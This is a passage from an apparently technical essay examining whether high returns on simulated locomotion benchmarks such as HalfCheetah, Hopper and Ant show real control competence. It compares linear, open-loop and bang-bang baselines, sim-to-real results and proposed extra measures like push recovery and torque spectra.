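| Puppeteer more natural | 449 | 97.6% |
| Equally natural | 9 | 2.0% |
| TD-MPC2 more natural | 2 | 0.4% |

The paper's main text gives 4% for "equally natural" and none for TD-MPC2, but the counts in its appendix support the figures above.

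This is very strong evidence that motion data changed how the humanoid's movement looked without generally lowering return. It also confirms that very different movements can produce similar returns. But the 460 answers were about only ten pairs of clips, so the result is less certain for movements outside those clips.

Hansen and colleagues call the rolling an example of reward hacking. In this report's terms it is probably a reward fault, since the designers rewarded speed and got it. Their rules were supposed to end an episode when anything other than a foot touched the floor, so it is unclear why rolling didn't end it. The steps may not have counted as floor. Nobody asked the students whether either movement was physically possible, and the paper reports no test with different contacts or a smaller physics timestep.

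### Where the recordings run out

A policy can struggle if the recordings don't cover what the task needs. In *AMP*, a humanoid trained only on walking clips never ran, and its return on a task with varying target speeds was 0.46. With only running clips, the return was 0.63 because the humanoid couldn't slow down enough. With the full set of gaits, it was 0.90.

The recorded body also differs from the simulated one. *DeepMimic* copied human joint angles onto a model of Atlas, a humanoid robot that weighs nearly four times as much as the standard character, and trained new policies for it. Atlas walked as well as the lighter character, with a return of 0.988 against 0.985, but it scored lower on running (0.846 against 0.951) and on a spinkick (0.477 against 0.748). A robot may be unable to reproduce a fast human movement exactly, and *AMP* notes that some recorded movements may be physically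 impossible for the character.

A gait that suits an animal may also waste energy on a robot, because the robot's legs, motors and weight differ from the animal's. Fu and colleagues make this point about reference motions in general. The German Shepherd recordings did lower the A1's cost of transport, but only compared with the two other rewards in that experiment.

Adversarial priors have an additional weakness called **mode collapse**, in which the policy imitates a few of the recorded behaviours and ignores the rest. In theory, the discriminator should discourage this. If p_data and p_policy are the frequencies of a movement in the recordings and in the policy's behaviour, the ideal score without the gradient penalty is

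D = (p_data − p_policy) / (p_data + p_policy)

If the recordings contain five equally common gaits, a policy that reproduces all five equally often has D = 0 and a style reward of 0.75, while a policy that uses only one has D = −0.67 and a style reward of 0.31.

But the task reward can outweigh this loss. With equal weights, it does so if the single gait raises the task reward by more than 0.44. Real discriminators are also imperfect, and *AMP* reports that policies trained on large, varied datasets tend to copy only a small part of them, even when other recorded behaviours would suit the task better.

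Policies can also get stuck on movements that avoid the hard part of a motion clip. *AMP* trained a humanoid to copy a front flip, but the humanoid tended to shuffle forwards without flipping. When the discriminator didn't receive joint and body speeds, a humanoid that should have rolled across the ground sometimes held a fixed pose on the ground instead. Both behaviours are local optima of the imitation reward, so motion data can replace one poor solution with another.

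### Natural is not the same as physically valid

*DeepMimic* trained a simulated humanoid to copy a spinkick and a cartwheel recorded on Earth, but under the Moon's gravity, which is about a sixth as strong. The spinkick's return was 0.792, compared with 0.748 in the main results for Earth, and the cartwheel's was 0.688, compared with 0.804. The imitation score is therefore a poor indicator of whether the gravity is right. A controller trained this way could look convincing and still fall at once on Earth.

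Friction can be even harder to see. Characters trained with *AMP* lean into turns, as people do. A runner who takes a bend with a 3-metre radius at 4.5 metres per second needs a friction coefficient of at least

v² / (g × radius) = 4.5² / (9.81 × 3) ≈ 0.69

If the simulated floor has a friction coefficient of 1.9, like Walker2d's feet in version 5, the runner gets round the bend easily. Its lean is correct for that speed and bend, and a viewer couldn't tell from it how much grip the floor provides. On a carpet with a coefficient of 0.5, the runner would slip unless it slowed to about 3.8 metres per second.

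The opposite mistake is to reject a gait because it looks odd. If the goal is a fast robot, whether a gait works on hardware matters more than how graceful it looks. ANYmal's record-setting run looked unnatural but worked on the physical robot, and a motion prior trained on dogs might have kept the controller from learning that gait.

In 2025, Gao and colleagues' policies for the Unitree G1 humanoid tracked human movements on the real robot, but they did so more closely after retraining in the corrected simulator. The human reference motions were the same before and after, so the improvement came from making the simulated robot behave more like the real one.

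## Does a high return show competence at control?

People use a high return to support three claims: that the policy controls this body well, that the training algorithm learns well in general, and that the method will work on robots. Each claim needs its own evidence. An algorithm can train an excellent policy for HalfCheetah and fail on other bodies, and a policy can make a simulated body run well using commands that no real motor could follow.

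A return directly shows only that a policy collected a certain amount of this reward, in this engine, from almost the same starting pose each time.

### Linear policies and small pushes

To find out whether a task requires an ability, researchers can test a controller that lacks it. If that controller still scores well, a high return on the task isn't evidence of the ability.

Rajeswaran, Lowrey and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Generalization and Simplicity in Continuous Control*, did this for neural networks. They trained two simpler kinds of policy on the Gym tasks. In the linear policy, each torque is a weighted sum of the sensor readings plus a constant. The RBF policy first passes random mixtures of the readings through a sine function and then takes a weighted sum of the results. The table compares their final returns with scores that the Gym website listed for neural networks trained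 with TRPO:

| Body | Linear policy | RBF policy | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 366 | 365 | 131 |
| Hopper | 3,651 | 3,810 | 3,668 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,149 | 6,620 | 4,800 |
| Walker2d | 5,234 | 5,867 | 5,594 |
| Ant | 4,607 | 4,816 | 5,007 |
| Humanoid | 6,440 | 6,849 | 6,482 |

The linear policy's return is never more than 14% below the neural network's. The Swimmer result probably reflects mainly a weak baseline, since the baseline's return of 131 is almost exactly that of the curled-up, flailing policy that Henderson and colleagues filmed.

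These tasks therefore don't require a neural network, as the random-search results also showed. The linear policies may still be good at control. Engineers balance many real machines with linear feedback, and the linear Humanoid policy needed about 80,000 training episodes to reach a return of 5,280.

Tests with pushes give stronger evidence that a high return doesn't show competence at control. A trained walker walked very well when it started upright and close to its usual stride, but a small push made it fall, and it couldn't get up. A trained swimmer couldn't turn back if something changed its heading. Rajeswaran and colleagues blame the narrow range of starting states and the rules that end an episode after a fall. Under these conditions, a walker is almost never off balance during training and never lies on the ground.

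They then changed the tasks. Some walker episodes started with the body lying down, and the swimmer and ant started with random headings. They also removed the termination rules and rewrote the reward. For Hopper and Walker2d it became

v − 3(z − z*)² − 0.1 a²

where v is the forward speed, z is the height of the torso, z* is the desired height and a² is the sum of squared commands. The weight on a² is a hundred times the Gymnasium default for these two bodies.

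The new policies learned to get up and then walk or hop. To test them, Rajeswaran and colleagues pushed the hopper and walker for half a second along their direction of travel and measured how far they got. Policies trained from varied starting states did best, although no one had pushed them during training. Linear policies could also get up and move forward on the new, harder walker task, but they walked less efficiently than the RBF policies, even though the two types had scored alike on the original task.

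This is good evidence that a policy can get a high return on the original tasks while controlling only one narrow cycle of movement. It fits the results from *Learning to Locomote*, where a modest change in starting pose cut a Walker2D policy's return by about three-quarters in a different engine.

Rajeswaran and colleagues also made some bodies heavier or weakened their motors. They write that most of the tasks are easy if the body has enough power, and that weaker bodies moved more realistically. They give no measurements for this, but the claims fit the idea that strong motors, as well as soft contacts, make these tasks easy.

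### Running without a sense of balance

Raffin, Sigaud and colleagues (2024), in *An Open-Loop Baseline for Reinforcement Learning Locomotion Tasks*, removed far more than the neural network. Their controller moves each joint along a fixed wave, whatever happens to the body. The target angle for a joint is

q̄ = A sin(θ + φ) + B

where A is the size of the swing, B is its centre and φ is the joint's place in the cycle. The phase θ advances at one rate while the sine is positive and at another while it is negative, and all joints share these two rates. A search program adjusts these numbers, about a dozen in all, by comparing the returns of whole episodes.

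A low-level controller reads each joint's angle and speed and turns the target angles into torques. The standard tasks don't include such a controller, so the oscillators get some help that the other methods lack. But nothing in the system senses the body's height, tilt or forward speed.

The table gives average returns over ten seeds on version 4 of the tasks. Soft Actor-Critic (SAC) is a popular algorithm that rewards the policy for varying its actions during training. Each method trained for a million steps, except the oscillators in the last column, which trained for three million.

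| Body | SAC | PPO | DDPG | Random search | Oscillators | Oscillators, longer search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 240 | 334 | 25 | 267 | 356 | 357 |
| HalfCheetah | 10,538 | 1,770 | 11,267 | 2,195 | 2,400 | 4,003 |
| Hopper | 4,039 | 1,817 | 1,240 | 2,538 | 1,241 | 2,056 |
| Walker2d | 3,192 | 1,817 | 563 | 444 | 1,508 | 2,500 |
| Ant | 4,514 | 796 | 265 | 1,241 | 1,235 | 2,130 |

PPO's entries for Hopper and Walker2d are identical, including their standard errors, so one of them is probably a copying mistake.

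The clearest case is Swimmer, where two sine waves at 0.62 cycles per second, slightly out of phase, get the highest score in the row. A top return on Swimmer therefore doesn't show that a controller can react to the state of the body.

On HalfCheetah, a return of 2,400 means an average speed of at least 2.4 metres per second. The oscillators reach this without sensing whether the cheetah is upright. The policy trained with SAC runs more than four times as fast, so reaching the highest scores on HalfCheetah may well require feedback.

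The survival bonus inflates the Ant and Hopper scores. An Ant that stands still with its motors off scores nearly 1,000, which is more than PPO scored. Raffin and colleagues describe the oscillators as comparable to PPO overall, but matching PPO on Ant takes very little skill. An oscillating Hopper that scores 1,241 may have stayed up the whole episode and moved forward at 0.24 metres per second, or it may have gone faster and fallen.

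The study also tested sensor failure. SAC's scores fell quickly when just one sensor reading was noisy. SAC trained with noise in that reading learned to ignore the reading and coped much better. The ordinary SAC policy had come to depend on a reading it didn't need, and its return did not show this. Sensor faults didn't affect the oscillators, but random pushes of 5 newtons lowered their scores because they have no way to respond.

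*A Pontryagin Perspective on Reinforcement Learning* (Eberhard, Vernade and Muehlebach, 2025) presents algorithms that learn a fixed sequence of commands instead of a policy, so the controller uses no feedback. They outperformed the study's baselines on a pendulum and two high-dimensional MuJoCo tasks. A fixed sequence can work in a simulator that starts from nearly the same state every time and responds identically to the same commands. On a real floor, the same commands are less likely to produce the same motion.

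### Full torque or nothing

Most learned policies can choose any torque between −1 and 1. *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?* (Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues, 2021) restricts them to the two extremes, so a body with six motors has just 64 possible commands.

They made this change in four quite different algorithms, including PPO and SAC, and trained them on tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite with four seeds each. The learning curves for on-off control generally match those for ordinary control, including on Cheetah, Walker and Quadruped, though a precise comparison isn't possible because they don't list final scores. The main exceptions are tasks with a pole on a cart, where the reward penalises torque and the pole needs only small corrections once it is upright.

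Ordinary policies also drifted towards the extremes on many tasks, even though they could have chosen gentler torques. A short calculation shows why. Let k be the amount by which one extra unit of torque raises future reward at a given moment, and let w be the weight of the torque penalty. In a simplified system where torque acts linearly, the best command a is the one that maximises

k a − w a²

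If the torque penalty's weight w is zero, the best choice is full torque in the direction given by the sign of k. Otherwise it is a = k/(2w), limited to the range −1 to 1. With HalfCheetah's weight of 0.1, full torque is best whenever k is beyond ±0.2. With Hopper's weight of 0.001, the threshold is ±0.002, so the penalty hardly ever makes a gentler command better. The Cheetah, Walker and Quadruped tasks in the study have no torque penalty.

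On-off control might have done well only because large random torques explore more. To remove most of the effect of exploration, Seyde and colleagues trained on-off policies to copy ordinary policies that were already trained. The copies did well on every task except the Humanoid's. A high return on most of these tasks is therefore no evidence that a policy can apply a moderate force when the task requires one.

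Switching between extremes can be good control, and it is often provably the best strategy when the only goal is to minimize time. It was also as robust as ordinary control when the researchers added sensor noise, delays and missing readings. They suggest that the simulated body's inertia smooths out the jumps in torque. On a real robot, the same switching wastes energy and causes wear, but the benchmark has little or no penalty for either.

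Adding a penalty is an imperfect fix. Penalties on large and abrupt commands made the policies smoother, but the gaits became only slightly more robust, and the Quadruped scored lower on the original reward. In versions of the tasks where reward was rare, a torque penalty stopped ordinary policies from learning at all, because they avoided the penalty by keeping still and never found the reward.

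### One Hopper, three versions

An algorithm that learns well in general should succeed on two versions of the same task. Hopper is a convenient test because it is in both Gym and the Control Suite. *Can we hop in general?* (Voelcker, Hussing and Eaton, 2024) compares SAC with two algorithms that learn a model of how the body moves. Model-Based Policy Optimization (MBPO) uses its model to generate extra training data. Aligned Latent Models (ALM) uses a single objective to learn a model, a policy and a compressed description of the body's state.

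They trained each algorithm with 30 seeds on the Gym Hopper, on the same Hopper without its termination rule, and on the Control Suite's Hopper:

| Version | SAC | MBPO | ALM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gym | learns the task | as good as SAC or better | as good as SAC or better |
| Gym without termination | about the same | struggles | about the same |
| Control Suite | struggles | earns nothing | earns nothing |

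Gym's termination rule ends an episode after a fall, while Control Suite episodes continue. This difference may explain part of MBPO's failure, but it can't explain why ALM earned nothing in Control Suite, because removing the rule in Gym made little difference to ALM.

The versions differ in other ways too. The Control Suite's Hopper has an extra link in its torso and one more joint to control. Its reward is bounded, and is zero when the body has fallen over. Voelcker and colleagues didn't test these differences separately, so the cause of the gap is still unknown. Adding the extra joint to the Gym version, and then the Control Suite's reward, would narrow it down.

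With 30 seeds, bad luck is an unlikely explanation. A better objection is that all three algorithms ran with settings from papers that had used Gym. Voelcker and colleagues tried retuning some of the settings for MBPO and ALM, but it didn't help. TD-MPC2 also uses a learned model and performs strongly on the harder version, so the result doesn't show that learned models are unsuited to it.

The two Hoppers have different sensors and commands. If a change of that size can reduce a leading algorithm to zero, I think a score on one Hopper is very weak evidence about learning in general, even if nobody should expect the same results from both. Voelcker and colleagues contrast this with ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark where the ranking of models held up on new test data.

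A similar problem appears in an algorithm that gets no reward for the task. Diversity Is All You Need trains a policy to produce behaviours that a second network can tell apart. On the Gym Hopper, the original experiments produced a variety of hops and other dynamic movements. On the Control Suite's Hopper, the body moved into one of several distinct poses and stayed there. Still poses are easy to tell apart, and the Control Suite doesn't end an episode when the body falls, so nothing discourages lying on the floor. The dynamic movements in the original experiments therefore came partly from Gym's termination rule, not just from the algorithm.

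The ranking of algorithms also changes from body to body within one suite. In the scores from Raffin and colleagues, DDPG has the highest return on HalfCheetah and the lowest or second lowest on the other four bodies. Results on all five bodies are therefore much better evidence of competence at control than results on one, though the five still share an engine and a similar reward.

### From the benchmark to the robot

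Raffin and colleagues took the comparison between SAC and oscillators to a cat-sized robot with four legs and springs in its eight joints. Both methods trained in PyBullet, with a model of the springs but not of the motors. The reward was simply the distance travelled forward, and there was no domain randomization. Each controller then ran on the real robot for ten episodes:

| Controller | Speed in simulation | Speed on the robot |
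|---|---|---|
| SAC | 0.81 m/s | 0.04 m/s |
| Oscillators | 0.55 m/s | 0.36 m/s |

The SAC policy performed best in simulation but lost 95% of its speed on the real robot. It had learned to send rapidly changing commands, which made the robot move jerkily and barely advance. The oscillators lost about 35% of their speed and still produced the fastest walk on record for that robot.

One objection is that walking robots now learn in simulation with similar algorithms, and they walk well. The Minitaur, for instance, learned to gallop with PPO. Raffin and colleagues note that the MuJoCo tasks served as a benchmark for algorithms that later ran on robots, and that roboticists use SAC and its variants. Their experiment also left out the remedies that a robotics team would normally apply.

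The earlier robot studies suggest that much of the improvement came from better motor models for the Minitaur and ANYmal and a better reward for the A1. The learning method stayed the same in each case.

There is less evidence about the opposite change, a different algorithm in an unchanged simulation. *Nautilus* (2026), a paper on a framework for running many robot-learning methods, trained PPO, SAC and TD3 on Loco-MuJoCo, a benchmark with models of humanoid and four-legged robots. All three learned to move, and a policy for a humanoid called the H1 also worked on the real robot. The three algorithms score very differently on the older tasks, so their shared success here may mean that the choice between them matters less than those scores suggest. But one benchmark isn't enough to show that, and these comparisons don't show that a much weaker algorithm would have worked.

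The best counterexample is a physical robot that needed little reward design. *The Open Ant* (Lupu, Spieler and colleagues, 2026) describes the robot, which is modelled on the Gymnasium Ant. It is about a third of the size of the simulated Ant but heavier, at 1.2 kg compared with 0.91 kg. Its reward at each step is only the distance moved in the desired direction, with no survival bonus or penalties. SAC learned to walk directly on the robot in about an hour, and succeeded in all five trials on each of two hardware versions. Since this training doesn't use a physics engine, the resulting gait can't depend on an error in one.

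However, much of the design had moved to other parts of the system. The policy sets target angles instead of torques, and each knee may move through only 20 degrees during this training. The motors are large for the robot's size, and its legs can't hit one another. The policy sends a new command every 0.12 seconds, compared with 60 times a second in Raffin's experiment, so it can't command vibrations faster than about 4 cycles per second. SAC also learned poorly on the hardware until the researchers multiplied the reward by 100.

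Lupu and colleagues also trained 2,304 policies in simulation without domain randomization, after matching the simulated motors to the real ones. They picked ten with simulated speeds spread evenly between 13 and 23 centimetres per second and ran each on the robot for ten minutes. All ten walked in the right direction, but their order changed on the robot, and the policy that was fastest in simulation came sixth.

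Some of that reshuffling may be due to chance, since each policy ran only once and the less proficient ones often got tangled in the robot's cable. Even so, the result suggests that a good score in a well-matched simulator can predict that a policy will walk on the robot, but not which policy will walk best. Benchmark papers mostly use returns to judge which policy is best. A faulty simulator can also reshuffle a ranking of robot-arm policies, as the corrected RoboTwin scores showed.

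### What newer benchmarks change

Researchers still use the old tasks. *CFG-Policy* (October 2026) evaluates a new training method on version 4 of HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker2d, Ant and Humanoid, and reports the average return over five runs. It describes Walker2d as a task of generating "a stable alternating gait". The reward has no term for alternating the legs, so an equally fast one-legged hop would score just as well. Version 4 of Walker2d still has the unequal foot friction, which could favour a lopsided gait.

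Such tasks are worth keeping because they are fast, free and familiar. They help catch programming errors, and researchers can compare new results with almost a decade of old ones. But a difference of a few hundred points is weak evidence for a claim about robots.

Newer tests address different parts of the problem:

| Test | Main change | What it still leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Loco-MuJoCo | models of humanoid and four-legged robots | whether the simulated contacts are accurate |
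| Open Ant | a physical robot with a matching simulation | whether results carry over to other bodies |
| Standard bodies with altered physics | policies must cope with changed bodies and floors | errors that every altered simulator shares |

*Dynamics Are Learned, Not Told* (2026) is an example of the last kind. It tests policies for Hopper, Walker2d, HalfCheetah and Ant while varying 8 to 36 parameters, depending on the body, for mass, joint damping, friction and motor strength. Success across all these variations is much stronger evidence of competence at control than success in a single fixed simulation. But the test leaves the contact softness and the physics step unchanged, so a gait that exploits either could still pass.

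The Open Ant goes furthest because it includes real contacts in the test. An overhead camera measures the robot's movement. The robot's parts cost about $2,200, or around $500 with cheaper motors, which many laboratories can afford. But learning on the robot can't run faster than real time, so thirty seeds of an 80-minute experiment would take 40 hours on one robot, not counting repairs.

Voelcker and colleagues also want research into which measurable properties of a benchmark predict which algorithm will succeed, such as how hard it is to find reward by exploring. Labels such as "legged robot" don't predict this. Until those properties are known, authors can at least explain why they chose their tasks and which of the tasks' rules their algorithm depends on.

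### Measures to report beside return

Authors can measure several other things with the simulator they already have. The easiest is the score of a trivial controller. For Ant, they could report the scores for standing still and for the oscillators, so readers could see that a return of 1,200 requires hardly any skill. The same table should also include distance travelled and episode length, which help distinguish running from merely surviving.

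**Recovery from pushes.** A force in newtons means little without the body's mass and the length of the push, so it is better to report the change in speed,

Δv = F t / m

where F is the force, t is how long it lasts and m is the mass of the body. If one of Raffin's 5-newton pushes lasts a single control step, it changes the Ant's speed by 5 × 0.05 / 0.911 ≈ 0.27 metres per second. The test should try several sizes and directions of push and spread them across the stride, because a leg in mid-swing can't respond like one on the ground. The result is then the share of episodes in which the body gets back to its earlier speed within, say, two seconds. To see whether a fallen body can get up, the tester also has to switch off the termination rule.

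A push test does little to reveal engine errors, since a gait that gains energy from the floor may recover very well. Rerunning the policy in another engine is more useful, as long as the test includes several ordinary gaits for comparison. A paper that claims one algorithm beats another should also report whether their ranking stays the same in the second engine, which matters more than how much each score drops.

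**Energy use.** The problem with the A1's vibrating policy showed up in its cost of transport but not in its speed-tracking score. A very low cost of transport is also worth checking, because surplus energy from the physics engine can make a policy that exploits it look efficient.

**Torque spectrum.** This shows how much of the torque signal lies at each frequency. To compute it, record each motor's torque through an episode, subtract the average, and take the Fourier transform A(f), which splits the signal into waves of different frequencies. The useful number is the share above the highest frequency f₀ that the intended motor can follow:

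S = Σ_{f > f₀} |A(f)|² / Σ_{f > 0} |A(f)|²

S, the share of a torque signal's power at frequencies too high for the motor to follow, separates two kinds of on-off control that look identical in a count of extreme commands. If a HalfCheetah policy alternates between full forward and full backward torque in time with its stride, at two cycles per second, more than 80% of the signal's power is at 2 Hz. If it reverses the torque at every control step, all of the power is at 10 Hz. For a motor that can follow commands up to 5 Hz, S is below 20% in the first case and 100% in the second, so the motor could reproduce most of the stride signal but almost none of the jitter.

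Contacts can shake the body at higher frequencies than the commands do, so the tester should also record the foot forces at every physics step and compute their spectrum the same way.
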